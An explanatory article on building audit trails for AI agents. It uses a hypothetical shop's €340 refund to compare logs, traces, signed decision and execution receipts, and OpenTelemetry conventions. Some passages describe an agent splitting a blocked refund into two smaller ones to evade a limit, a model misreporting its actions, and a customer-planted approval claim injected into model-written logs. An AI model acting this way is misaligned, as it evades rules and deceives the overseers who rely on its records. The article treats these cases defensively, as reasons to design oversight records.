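# Audit trails for AI agents: action records, decision receipts, SARIF and JUnit XML

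## What is an audit trail for an AI agent, and how does it differ from a log?

An audit trail is a chronological record that lets someone who did not run a system work out afterwards what it did. Accountants and computer-security staff relied on such records long before AI agents existed. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools (a database lookup, a payment, an email) and act on the results. A chatbot that only writes text leaves little to reconstruct beyond the text, but an agent that pays refunds moves other people's money, and a customer, manager or regulator may later want to know what it did, under which rule, and on whose authority.

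Agents are already common in business. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a guide for company security chiefs, cites a Google Cloud survey of 3,466 senior business leaders in which more than half had deployed agents and 39% had more than ten in production. (Google Cloud sells agent software, so the figures may run high.)

### How an agent pays a refund

A hypothetical online shop has a customer-support agent with three tools. The tool `read_account` looks up a customer's orders, `issue_refund` pays money back, and `send_email` writes to the customer. The shop requires a person to approve any refund above €200. One afternoon a customer writes that a €340 order never arrived, and by evening the shop has refunded the €340.

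Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It assembles the text that the model reads and carries out the model's tool calls, a tool call being one request to run one function. The refund goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the customer's message and a list of the three tools, with a description of each and the arguments it takes.
2. The model outputs a tool call: a structured request that names `read_account` and gives the customer's number.
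3. The harness runs the lookup and sends the result back to the model, along with everything that came before.
4. The model outputs a second call, for `issue_refund` with the amount 340. The harness checks the shop's rule, or ought to, and then calls the payment system.
5. The result goes back to the model, which asks for `send_email`. Once the email is out, the model writes a closing text with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

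A tool call is only a request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own," and OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, which lists refunds for lost orders among its example tools, describes the same cycle. A perfect transcript of the model's output would show that the model asked for a €340 refund, but not whether any money moved.

It might not show which order the refund was for. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments their code already knows. In its example, the model calls a refund function with no arguments, and the code adds the order number. Some tools also run outside the harness. Anthropic runs web search and a few others on its own servers, and they have usually finished by the time the response reaches the customer's application. The shop depends on Anthropic's account of that part of the run.

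### The Model Context Protocol

Something has to connect the harness to the systems that do the work. A common choice is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard that Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, traces to Anthropic in 2024. The announcement of its current version, by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, put downloads of the main software kits at close to half a billion a month. A program that offers tools is an MCP server. The harness acts as the client: it asks the server for a list of tools and then sends calls. With some compulsory metadata left out, the shop's refund would look like this:

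```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "issue_refund",
            "arguments": {"order": "A-1029", "amount_eur": 340}}}
```

The missing metadata covers the protocol version and the client software's name and capabilities. It doesn't include the €200 rule, the person who approved the payment (if anyone did) or the customer who complained. A full set of MCP messages would be a good record of what the harness requested and what the server returned, but it would contain very little about permission.

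Two features of the current version of the Model Context Protocol make its traffic harder to read afterward. First, the protocol dropped sessions in July 2026, so each request stands alone and any copy of a server can answer it. This helps large services run smoothly, but a server's own records no longer include a session number that links the account lookup to the refund. Developers who want that link must pass an identifier themselves. Second, a tool that needs confirmation answers the first request by asking for input, and the client sends the call again with the answer and, as the rules require, a new id. One approved refund can therefore appear as two calls.

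The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that clients log tool usage for audit purposes and that a person always be able to refuse a call. The logging recommendation is a single line in a list of security advice, and it leaves the contents of the log to the developer. MCP had its own logging feature, through which servers sent log messages to clients, but the July version deprecated it. The MCP documentation for Python developers warns against building on that feature and recommends Python's ordinary logging and traces instead.

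### Log, trace, audit trail, receipt

People use these words loosely, and the official definitions overlap too. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a log as a record of events in an organisation's systems and networks. That covers almost anything a program writes down. In the shop, the harness might write:

```
14:02:11 INFO issue_refund ok order=A-1029 amount=340
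```

A developer adds a log line to help find faults, chooses what to leave out, and can change the line later.

A trace has more structure. In *Traces*, OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides common tools for monitoring software, describes a trace as a set of "spans", each covering one unit of work. A span has a start time, an end time, its own identifier and its parent's identifier, and all the spans in a trace share one trace number. The shop's run would have a top span for the whole conversation and spans beneath it for each request to the model and each of the three tool calls. An engineer could quickly see that the lookup came before the refund and that the payment system took two seconds to answer.

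But engineers use the trace to check whether the software worked. By default a span has the status "unset", which OpenTelemetry defines as having completed without an error. A €340 refund that nobody approved completes without an error, so unless a developer has added a field for the approval, its span looks the same as that of a refund a manager approved.

The definition of an audit trail sets a higher bar. NIST's *audit trail* entry describes a chronological record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of the events around an operation, from start to result. A log qualifies as a log by containing events. An audit trail has to contain enough of them, which means that one can fail to be an audit trail by leaving something out. (The middle term is no help: NIST's *audit log* entry offers several definitions, one of which is simply a chronological record of system activities.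 A product with "audit log" on the label could be either thing.)

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) adds two requirements for language models. The record should be tamper-evident, so that later changes can be detected, and it should link technical events to human decisions such as approvals and waivers. The paper focuses much more on the life of a model, from training data through fine-tuning to deployment, than on single tool calls, but the link to approvals applies to those too. The shop's trail would need to link the refund request, the rule in force that day, the name of whoever approved the payment and the payment system's response.

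Receipts depend on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. Changing €340 to €140 in a record produces a completely different hash, and a good hash function is designed to make it infeasible to find two records with the same one. A signer uses a private key to compute a digital signature from the data. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the data and that nobody has altered it since. Neither tool can show that a record is true, because people can hash and sign false statements too. Hashes can also link records into a chain, which makes it harder to change or remove one unnoticed.

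A receipt is a signed record of a single event that people can copy, send to another company and check there. A decision receipt records that software applied a rule to a proposed action, and what the answer was. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes a format that gives the tool, the time and one of four answers: allow, deny, rate-limit or require approval. It can also include a hash of the rules in force. An execution receipt is made after the tool has returned, and records who acted, with which tool, and whether the call succeeded. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) describes one such format. The shop would want both kinds of receipt, because neither alone shows both that the €340 payment was permitted and that it was made.

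Both formats are Internet-Drafts written by individuals and hosted by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Such drafts expire after six months and are not IETF standards. Farley's company, ScopeBlind, sells receipt software.

### Why an ordinary log falls short

With conventional software, an investigator who finds a gap in the log can often read the code and rerun it with the same input. This works badly for agents. A language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, and its choice depends on everything in its context, including the account data, the earlier messages and the exact instructions that day. The same complaint might lead to a refund on Monday and a request for a photo of the parcel on Tuesday. An investigator can therefore recover little of what the harness didn't record at the time.

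*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that queries a database. The log shows the call but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action. In another case, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the email, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, a reviewer cannot tell whether the agent complied from the start or worked around a rule. The equivalent in the shop would be an agent that hits the €200 limit and tries again with two refunds of €170.

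The shop's log line also doesn't show who acted or on whose authority. If it named an actor, it would probably name the account under which the agent's software runs. That would leave out the customer who asked for money, the shop that gave the agent the power to pay, any supervisor who approved the payment, and the payment company. The chain of authority gets longer when one agent hands work to another. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows the second agent's call to an outside service but not that the first agent started the job. Recording the whole chain is hard. Aegis, a tool by some of the same researchers that intercepts and records tool calls, captures the immediate actor but only part of the chain behind it.

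Farley also points out that central logging requires trust in whoever runs it, because a dishonest or compromised operator can change or omit entries without anyone noticing. This is a vendor's argument for its own product, but it holds for any database with an administrator. If the shop has told its auditors that a person approves every refund above €200, it has a motive to alter or delete the records of any exceptions.

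Most of the problems probably have more innocent causes. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank investigating bad mortgage advice from its chatbot. They observe that in many current deployments, the necessary records are scattered across experiment trackers, build logs, configuration files and email threads. In the shop, the €200 rule might be in a configuration file that someone has since changed, the approval in a chat message and the payment record on the payment company's website.

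A log can serve as an audit trail if a developer writes the rule, the approver and the full arguments into every line and sends the lines to storage that the shop cannot alter. Nian and colleagues argue that good monitoring tools can still fall short, because a dashboard can show every prompt and tool name but lack approvals, callers' identities and any protection against editing. Monitoring tools could in principle provide all of these, but people don't usually set them up that way.

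### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, which are often used interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is a property of the system, which must produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. They divide auditability into five conditions. Auditing is using the evidence to reconstruct and judge what happened.

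In the shop, auditing happens after someone questions the refund, but auditability depends on what a developer chose months earlier to have the harness record. Even a diligent auditor can't make up for a missing field.

The central claim of *Auditable Agents* is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which nearly follows from those definitions. But an auditable system is not necessarily accountable, since an organization could keep a flawless trail that nobody ever reads. Ojewale and colleagues have a fuller notion of accountability, which requires records, identifiable people, some way to question them, and the possibility of consequences.

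Nian and colleagues also claim that auditors cannot get confident answers to basic questions from most agent systems deployed today. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. They cite a scan of six open-source agent projects, made with their own group's tool, that produced 617 security findings. Security flaws are a rough proxy for bad records. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that they examined no commercial deployments and did not fully audit any system.

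Some of the evidence about a refund may come from before launch, when the shop may have scanned the harness's code for flaws and tested the agent on sample complaints. Two long-established file formats hold such results. SARIF, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format, was designed to let different code-checking tools report their findings in a common layout. JUnit XML, named after a testing tool for Java, began as a way to report which automated tests passed, failed, hit an error or did not run.

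### What a reviewer would ask about the €340

Suppose a reviewer comes to the shop three months later with only a bank statement showing the payment. Nian and colleagues pose three questions about a misdirected email that also apply here.

**What happened?** The reviewer needs to know what the customer wrote, what `read_account` returned, which refund the model asked for, whether there were earlier attempts, and whether the payment company confirmed the transfer. The log line above covers a small part of this.

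Whether the payment was allowed depends on the rule in force at the time, which may differ from today's, and on whether a person approved this amount for this order before the money was sent. The answer may be yes, no, or that the record does not contain enough information to decide.

**Who was responsible?** The model proposed the refund and the harness carried it out, but neither can be held accountable, so the reviewer looks for a person. That might be a supervisor who approved the payment without reading the complaint, a developer who forgot to build the €200 check, or a manager who switched the check off during a busy week.

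## What should the record of one action contain?

Nian and colleagues work out which fields a record needs by starting from the verdict a reviewer wants to reach. A verdict that could survive a challenge has five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and what protects the supporting record from alteration. The system must meet one condition for each part.

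### Five conditions and how to measure them

The conditions are action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity. Nian and colleagues define two metrics for each.

Suppose the shop's log has one line per tool call and nothing else. A supervisor took nine minutes to approve the refund in a chat window that the log doesn't cover. Everything else took about a minute. The actions that matter are the lookup, the approval, the refund and the email. The shop has four rules. A person must approve any refund above €200, no refund can exceed the price of the order, the money must go back to the card used for the order, and no order can be refunded twice.

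| Condition | Metric | The shop's log |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions that appear at all | 3 of 4 |
| | Average share of the necessary fields present for each recorded action | about half |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases that appear | 3 of 4 |
| | Total size of the missing phases | 1 step, or 9 minutes |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules that a reviewer can decide from the record | 1 of 4 |
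| | Time from a violation until the record is enough to detect it | undefined, since no violation has come to light |
| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility | 0 of 4 |
| | Average number of links recovered in that chain | 0 |

The log scores "about half" on fields because the refund line includes the order and the amount but not the card that received the money or the payment company's reference. A log that listed every call but omitted all the arguments would look complete and have full coverage, but it would have almost no fidelity.

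The reviewer can check only the rule about double refunds, which requires just the order numbers and a log with no missing lines. The log does not include the order's price or the card.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable when its metrics reach thresholds that each organisation sets for itself, but they acknowledge that they offer no guidance on setting them. Averages can also mislead. An organisation whose log settles 19 of its 20 rules scores well even though the log can't settle the twentieth, and one with no written rules scores 100% by convention. The metrics are probably more useful for finding gaps than for grading systems.

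Evidence integrity, which depends on signatures and hash chains, is different because it determines how far a reviewer can trust the recorded facts about the refund, rather than adding new ones.

### Why one missing field can make a rule undecidable

Checking a record against a rule has three possible results: the action complied, it violated the rule, or the record doesn't contain enough information to decide. Nian and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that the third result occurs if any field the rule needs is missing from the record of every step in the run that could help decide it.

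Checking the shop's €200 rule requires the amount, the approval, the time of the approval and the time of the payment. The log has only the amount and the payment time. If it covers 10,000 refunds, 600 of them above €200, a reviewer can list those 600 in seconds but can't tell whether any given one complied. Another 10,000 lines in the same format would only lengthen the list. Recording approvals and their times would fix the problem for future refunds, but past refunds can be checked only if the approvals survive somewhere else, such as in the supervisor's chat history.

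An empty field means something different from a missing one. If the software always writes an approval field, and that field is `null` for this refund, then nobody approved the refund and the shop broke its rule. If the format has no approval field, a reader can't tell from the record whether anyone approved it. Nian and colleagues note the same ambiguity in their measure of phases, which can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase.

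The proposition is almost true by definition, and the paper calls it "not a deep result". Taken literally, it is also slightly too strong for rules with a condition. For example, a €90 refund complies with the €200 rule whether or not the log has an approval field, because the amount alone is enough to establish compliance.

A log can have all the fields and still not show whether an action was approved. For example, it might contain an approval and a €340 refund with nothing to connect them, so the approval could belong to another order.

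All this applies only to rules that software can check mechanically, such as "Refunds above €200 need approval." Nian and colleagues leave other rules, such as "Do not reveal anything that could identify the customer," as an open problem.

### Who acted, and for whom

The record needs a stable identifier for the agent and a way to trace its authority back to a person or organisation. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, observe that payment logs typically capture "payment executed" without linking it to anyone's intent or approval. Their sample record of an action has one field for the actor, one for the party on whose behalf it acts, and a list of everyone through whom the authority passed. Each participant may add to the list but not remove or reorder earlier names. (The authors work at Ericsson and Fraunhofer SIT, a German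 security research institute. Their Internet-Draft expired in November 2026.)

In the shop, it is unclear who belongs in the "on behalf of" field. The customer asked for the refund, but the shop gave the agent the power to pay it. A record with only the customer's name would suggest that customers can authorise their own refunds. Two fields are safer, one for the message that started the run and one for the source of the agent's authority.

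The receipt formats differ in whose identity they record. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires an identifier and a version number for the agent in every record. xkumakichi requires the identities of both the agent and the "caller" that delegated the work, though the two may be the same. Farley's decision receipt identifies its issuer and may include a trust tier for the agent, such as "signed-known" or "privileged", but it has no field for the agent's identity.

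### The action and its arguments

The record should contain the server's address and the tool's version as well as the tool's name, because different tools can share a name. The payment company's test and live systems may both offer a tool called `issue_refund`, but only the live one moves money. xkumakichi lists as a known limitation that two providers or versions sharing a tool name look identical in a receipt.

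The next item is the arguments, which here are the order and the amount. The three formats store hashes of them instead of the plain values, mainly to protect personal data. The reviewer cannot read the amount from a hash, so by Proposition 1 the €200 rule is undecidable from the receipt. The shop has to keep the arguments elsewhere and produce them on request, so that the reviewer can check them against the hash.

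Farley's draft is not quite consistent about raw tool arguments. It forbids them in receipts, but its optional field for the hash of a large input may include a preview of the first 256 characters. The refund's arguments are much shorter, so the preview would contain all of them. The draft also defines a separate receipt for spending, which requires the amount and currency but deliberately excludes the agent's identity and the chain of delegation.

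### The rule and its digest

A reviewer who reads "refund policy applied" in a record can't tell which policy was applied. Sharif's draft has an optional field for the rule's identifier, and an example in the first version was `payment-policy-v3.2`. But someone can edit the policy file and forget to change the version number.

A policy digest solves this by deriving the label from the rules themselves. Farley's draft sets out the construction:

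1. Hash each rule file separately, over its exact bytes.
2. List the file names with their hashes, sorted by name, and add the name of the software that evaluates the rules and the name of this construction.
3. Write the list in a canonical form of JSON, with keys in a fixed order and no spare spaces, so that everyone gets the same bytes.
4. Hash the result.

If the shop's rules were in one file for Cedar, a language for access rules, the list would look like this, with the hash shortened:

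```json
{"construction": "acta-policy-digest-v1",
 "engine": "cedar",
 "files": [{"name": "refunds.cedar", "sha256": "7a1e..."}]}
```

Changing €200 to €400 in `refunds.cedar` changes the file's hash and therefore the digest. Each file needs its own hash because joining the files first would lose the boundaries between them. For example, files containing "ab" and "c" would produce the same joined text as files containing "a" and "bc".

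The digest counts as evidence only if a reviewer who has never dealt with the shop can recompute it. The issuer therefore publishes the files and the construction at a web address that contains the digest, or shares them privately. Sharing them privately would suit a shop that doesn't want fraudsters to read its refund rules.

Suppose instead that the shop supplies a digest and a rule file but won't say how it computed the digest. The reviewer hashes the file and gets a different value. The shop's software may have stripped out comments before hashing, or this may be the wrong file. The reviewer can't tell, and has to take the shop's word for which rules applied. Farley calls such a digest "an opaque label, not a commitment". Before version 0.10.0, ScopeBlind's own software produced such digests, cut to 16 characters and computed differently for each rule engine.

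Under the draft, anyone checking a digest should compare it with the policy now in force. That makes sense for a permission an agent presents today. But someone reviewing a September action three months later needs the policy that was in force in September, so the shop has to keep every old version.

A matching digest identifies the set of rules but doesn't prove that the software applied them correctly. It also covers only the rule files. If a rule allows any supervisor to approve an action and the list of supervisors is in a staff database, the digest doesn't cover the list.

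### The decision and the approver

The shop needs more than a yes-or-no field because it must also be able to record that the software held the refund until a person looked at it. Farley's "require approval" does this, and a later receipt records what happened to the held action.

The trail should include refusals as well as approvals. Without the blocked attempt, an agent's switch to two refunds of €170 would look like two small, proper payments. xkumakichi's format covers execution attempts and has no value for "denied", so it would probably not show the switch. Sharif requires the software to record a denial before the action could have run, and offers nine standard reason codes. None of them means "over the limit", so the shop would have to create its own code. Farley also defines a separate receipt that can record whether a policy blocked the call or the agent declined to make it.

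When a person approves a refund, the record should include who approved it, when, the order and the amount. Without the order and amount, one approval could cover a different refund, or several. In Kuehlewind and Birkholz's design, an approval is a change in the agent's permissions, recorded with the old state, the new state and the person who caused the change. Their sample approval gives an agent broad permission to write to a calendar. The shop would want a much narrower one that lets the agent refund €340 on order A-1029, once.

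The record should also show what the approver saw. A supervisor who read the complaint and the courier's tracking page made a different decision from one who clicked "approve" on a box that said only "Refund pending". Sharif's draft has an optional field for this, which holds a hash of the context given to the person the agent escalated to. But it has no field designed for recording a simple approval. The closest is "human override", which covers cases where someone intervened in the agent's action.

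Farley's draft has no approver field, but a receipt can include a list of evidence. An approval would fit there under "authorization" or "consent". The draft warns that a signed statement in this list isn't tied to the receipt around it and may appear in many receipts. The reviewer therefore has to check that the approval was for this refund.

### Why an "allow" does not show that the refund went out

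The software writes a decision receipt when it applies the rule, before the refund is attempted. The payment company might then reject the transfer, the harness might crash, or the customer's card might have expired. Farley's draft describes an "allow" receipt as recording "permission, not performance". It warns against concluding that a refund took place because the software allowed it, or that the software blocked the refund because no execution receipt exists.

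An audit trail therefore needs an execution receipt that links to the decision the action relied on. Farley's draft says this too, but doesn't define a format for such a receipt. Of its six receipt types, two record the results of contests and debates between AI agents, and none records a completed tool call. The draft also defines one field as the state of the sandbox at the time of the decision, but later says that the same field marks a receipt as written after execution.

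The worked example in Sharif's first version, from March 2026, unintentionally illustrates the problem. An agent sends £500, and the record of the payment call gives the outcome as "success". No record of the payment system's response follows, although the example includes one for the earlier sanctions check. A reader can't tell whether "success" means that the agent sent the request or that the money arrived. The amount appears only in an optional field intended for the estimated cost of an action.

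Sharif's August revision added a required field for whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. Under the revised draft, an AI system that counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act must write a record before any payment and is expected to write a second one afterwards that refers back to the first. The word "success" still has two meanings. In the first record it means that the payment may go ahead, and in the second it means that the payment worked.

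*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a design pattern that writes an entry before each action, after it, and when it fails. If the harness crashes partway through a payment, the trail may contain only the "before" entry, but the reviewer at least knows to ask the payment company whether the payment went through.

Success also needs a careful definition. In xkumakichi's format, a call succeeded if it met the agent's own criterion, which might be only that the payment company replied. A payment reference is better evidence, because the reviewer can look it up in another company's records. If the payment company doesn't answer within 30 seconds, the money may or may not have moved, and recording the call as a failure could lead someone to pay the customer twice.

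### Model, configuration, time and earlier steps

A new model or edited instructions can change what an agent does, so the record should identify the model and include a hash of the configuration, which covers the instructions and the list of tools. Sharif makes the model's name optional and suggests storing the configuration hash once, at the start of a session. Storing it once is enough if every later record includes the session number and any change gets its own record.

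The three formats use timestamps differently. Farley's timestamp is when the software made the receipt, Sharif's is when the event occurred, and xkumakichi's is when the call finished. The order matters for the €200 rule because the approval has to come before the payment. If the shop combined receipts in different formats, a slow payment could seem to have started later than it did. Separate fields for the approval, start and finish times avoid this.

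The word "parent" is similarly ambiguous. In Sharif's draft, a record's parent is the record before it, while in Kuehlewind and Birkholz's sample action, it is the conversation record that prompted the action. A reviewer can use the link to the previous record to notice gaps, and the link to the prompt to see why the agent acted. The shop needs a third link, from the execution to the decision that permitted it.

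All these records also need a shared number for the run. Farley's optional identifier for the Model Context Protocol session won't do, since the protocol no longer has sessions. (Sharif and Yu also provide for recording the agent's reasoning, which raises the separate question of how far to believe it.)

### What the three drafts require

The table compares Farley's decision receipt in revision 03, Sharif's format in revision 01 and xkumakichi's XAIP receipt in revision 02.

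| Field | Farley | Sharif | xkumakichi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment described | The decision | Before, during or after the action; required | The finished call |
| Agent | None; optional trust tier | Required | Required |
| Party that delegated | None | No general field | Required |
| Tool name | Required | Required for tool calls | Required |
| Arguments | Optional hash | Required hash for tool calls | Required hash |
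| Rule | Optional digest | Optional identifier | None |
| Decision | Required; four values | Required, as part of "outcome" | None |
| Approver | No field; optional evidence list | Optional | None |
| What the approver saw | None | Optional hash, in escalation records | None |
| Result of the call | None | Required outcome; hash of any tool response | Required success flag and hash |
| Model | None | Optional | None |
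| Time | Required; receipt made | Required; event occurred | Required; call finished |
| Earlier record | Optional hash | Required identifier and hash | None |
| Signature | Required | Optional | Required from the agent; recommended from the caller |

No column would be enough for the €200 rule. A receipt can conform to any of the three drafts and still lack the rule, the approver and the model, so conformance gives a buyer only weak assurance. *Compliance Receipts Profile* (Gomes Marques, 2026) addresses part of this problem by making some of Farley's optional fields compulsory and requiring a timestamp from an outside service.

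These drafts are works in progress by individuals, and they change quickly. Sharif's draft had no field for before and after in March. The IETF's tracker listed that March version with no intended status, although its header says "Standards Track". xkumakichi's draft expires on December 21, 2026, and the other two expire in early 2027. Anyone who builds on any of them should expect to rewrite their software.

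Time and storage are not strong reasons to leave fields out. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, their own tool, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call to check the rules and write a signed record with the full arguments, the output and the decision. A model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. Sharif estimates that a record with optional fields takes up 800 to 2,000 bytes, so an agent that produces 10,000 records a day would need 10 to 20 megabytes a day. Full copies of what each approver saw would need more space, but privacy is the bigger problem with them.

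### Two records for the €340

The pair below combines ideas from the drafts but conforms to none of them. Its hashes and signatures are invented and shortened. The order number and amount, which the drafts would hash, are in plain text for readability.

When the agent first asked for the refund, at 13:52, the software held the call and wrote a record, `dec-0411`, with the decision "require_approval". The supervisor approved it nine minutes later, and the software then wrote this:

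```json
{
  "record_id": "dec-0412",
  "record_type": "decision",
  "time": "2026-09-03T14:02:09Z",
  "run_id": "run-7731",
  "previous_record": {"id": "dec-0411", "hash": "sha256:91c4..."},
  "triggered_by": "customer-message-20881",
  "agent": {
    "id": "support-agent",
    "version": "3.4.1",
    "model": "example-model-2026-08",
    "config_hash": "sha256:5e0b..."
  },
  "authority_chain": ["shop", "support-team", "support-agent"],
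  "action": {
    "tool": "issue_refund",
    "tool_version": "2.0",
    "server": "https://payments.example/live",
    "arguments": {"order": "A-1029", "amount_eur": 340}
  },
  "rule": {
    "id": "refunds-above-200",
    "policy_digest": "sha256:c07d..."
  },
  "decision": "allow",
  "reason": "approved_by_person",
  "approval": {
    "approver": "supervisor-12",
    "time": "2026-09-03T14:01:52Z",
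    "covers": {"order": "A-1029", "amount_eur": 340, "uses": 1},
    "context_shown_hash": "sha256:2fa8..."
  },
  "recorded_by": "refund-gateway",
  "signature": "b31f..."
}
```

Two seconds later the payment company answered, and the software wrote the execution record:

```json
{
  "record_id": "exe-0413",
  "record_type": "execution",
  "run_id": "run-7731",
  "previous_record": {"id": "dec-0412", "hash": "sha256:d85a..."},
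  "permitted_by": "dec-0412",
  "agent_id": "support-agent",
  "started_at": "2026-09-03T14:02:09Z",
  "finished_at": "2026-09-03T14:02:11Z",
  "action": {
    "tool": "issue_refund",
    "tool_version": "2.0",
    "server": "https://payments.example/live",
    "arguments": {"order": "A-1029", "amount_eur": 340}
  },
  "outcome": "success",
  "result": {
    "payment_reference": "PAY-88213",
    "amount_eur": 340,
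    "response_hash": "sha256:0c6e..."
  },
  "recorded_by": "refund-gateway",
  "signature": "7e42..."
}
```

The arguments appear in both records because the call that ran may differ from the call that the supervisor approved. A reviewer can compare the amounts that the agent requested, the supervisor approved, the software sent and the payment company confirmed. The recorded times show that the approval came before the payment. The reviewer can use the digest to find the rules of September 3, and the payment reference to find the payment in the payment company's own books.

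If the supervisor had never answered, `dec-0411` would be the only record. If the software had skipped the check, `approval` would be `null`, and the reviewer could call the refund a violation. If the payment company had not replied in time, the outcome should be "unknown", and another record should follow once someone had found the payment on the bank statement or confirmed that it wasn't there.

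## Who should write the record, and can the agent's own account be used?

Both records of the €340 refund name `refund-gateway` as the software that wrote them. A gateway is a program that sits between the harness and the tools, so calls have to pass through it. The shop could instead have relied on the agent's own account, or on records from the harness, the payment company or the operating system. For the €200 rule, the gateway is probably the best single choice because it has access to the rule, the approval and the payment request. But it can't record what the model read before requesting the refund, and its only evidence that the money moved is the payment company's reply.

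### Five places to make the record

| Place | What a record made there can contain | What it misses | Who could alter it or keep things out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | The plan and reasons that the model states | Anything the model omits or gets wrong | The model, and anyone whose text it reads |
| The harness | Everything the model read and wrote, each tool call, each result | Actions that bypass the harness | The shop's developers, or an agent with access to the harness's files |
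| A gateway | The call, the rule, the decision, the approval, the tool's reply | The conversation behind the call, and calls that go around the gateway | Whoever runs the gateway |
| The tool's own system | Whether the payment went through, when, and to which card | The complaint, the rule and the approver | The payment company, but not the shop |
| The operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections made | What those actions mean, such as the amount of a refund | The machine's administrator |

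The agent is the least reliable author of the record. If the shop tells the model to write a log entry after each step, the entries will be easy to read but may be wrong, because the model writes them from the text in its context, and some of that text comes from customers. A customer who adds "for the record, a supervisor has approved this" to a complaint may get that claim into the log. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, therefore assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. In their design, ordinary code writes every record to a store that the agent can't change. They cite a study of a simple check on where information came from. One planted line of text defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged, and tying each result to the call that produced it fixed the flaw.

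A recorder in the harness can capture the most, because the harness assembles the model's input and carries out its calls. It is also easy to add. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes software that attaches to hooks already present in common agent frameworks, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents. But if a script calls the payment system directly, the harness will have no record of the call.

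Recording a decision also requires software that makes the decision. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of agents' instruction files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. If the shop's €200 rule exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, nothing outside the model applies it, and the only "decision" to record is the agent's claim that it followed the rule.

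A gateway is hard to bypass if it alone holds the key to the payment company's system, because a script that goes around it can't pay anyone. Records can still go missing when the gateway crashes or restarts. *Mandato* (2026), which describes a gateway that enforces signed permissions, sets out a plan to test for this by restarting the gateway on purpose, cutting off its decision service, and counting what share of the calls that reached the tools have a matching record. The target is 100%, and any gap counts as a defect.

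The shop could run a similar check every month by comparing the payment company's list of refunds with the gateway's records. A refund that appears only on the company's list means that the gateway lost a record or that someone has another key. The comparison is useful because the shop can't edit the company's list. The check doesn't work for `read_account`, which queries the shop's own database.

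Recording in the operating system catches software that skips its own log. To open a file or a network connection, a program has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a tool for agents on high-performance computers that intercepts these requests in the Linux kernel and passes them to a central verifier. In the shop, it would probably show an encrypted connection to the payment company but not the €340 amount sent over it. The paper's harmless test cases cover 42 actions in six workflows, too few to estimate how often such a tool would raise false alarms in daily use.

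Only software that is running when the agent acts can both observe the action and create protected evidence of it. Nian and colleagues point out that a scan before launch can find a missing log statement but can't observe a real run, while an investigator afterward has to work with whatever evidence survived.

### What an OpenTelemetry trace contains

Many companies will start with the traces they already collect. OpenTelemetry publishes conventions for generative AI, which are agreed names for the spans and fields, so that different monitoring tools can read the same trace. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows how a run appears under them, and the refund would look like this:

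```
invoke_agent support-agent
  chat example-model-2026-08
  execute_tool read_account
  chat example-model-2026-08
  execute_tool issue_refund
  chat example-model-2026-08
  execute_tool send_email
  chat example-model-2026-08
```

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires a model-call span to name the operation, the provider and, if available, the requested model. It recommends adding the model that answered, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the reason the model stopped. A tool span should include the tool's name and the call's identifier.

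By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out a tool call's arguments and result, as well as the text the model read and wrote, because they can be large and sensitive. Unless a developer switches them on, the trace shows that the agent called `issue_refund` but not that it asked for €340. For production systems with sensitive data, the conventions recommend storing the content separately and putting a reference to it on the span.

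The conventions are still unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, that they still had "Development" status, and that the repository had no official release as of August 21. (Wang's post appears on the site of TrueFoundry, which sells an AI gateway.) Under the conventions, existing software should also keep its old field names unless a user opts in to the new ones. Two services at the same company may therefore use different names for the same thing, and a reviewer who searches for one name will miss records that use the other.

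Adoption is growing anyway. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began exporting traces from its platform in October as a public beta. These traces could give the shop an account of its model calls that doesn't come from its own harness. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes tests in which teams of agents write the code that produces the traces and engineers review that code.

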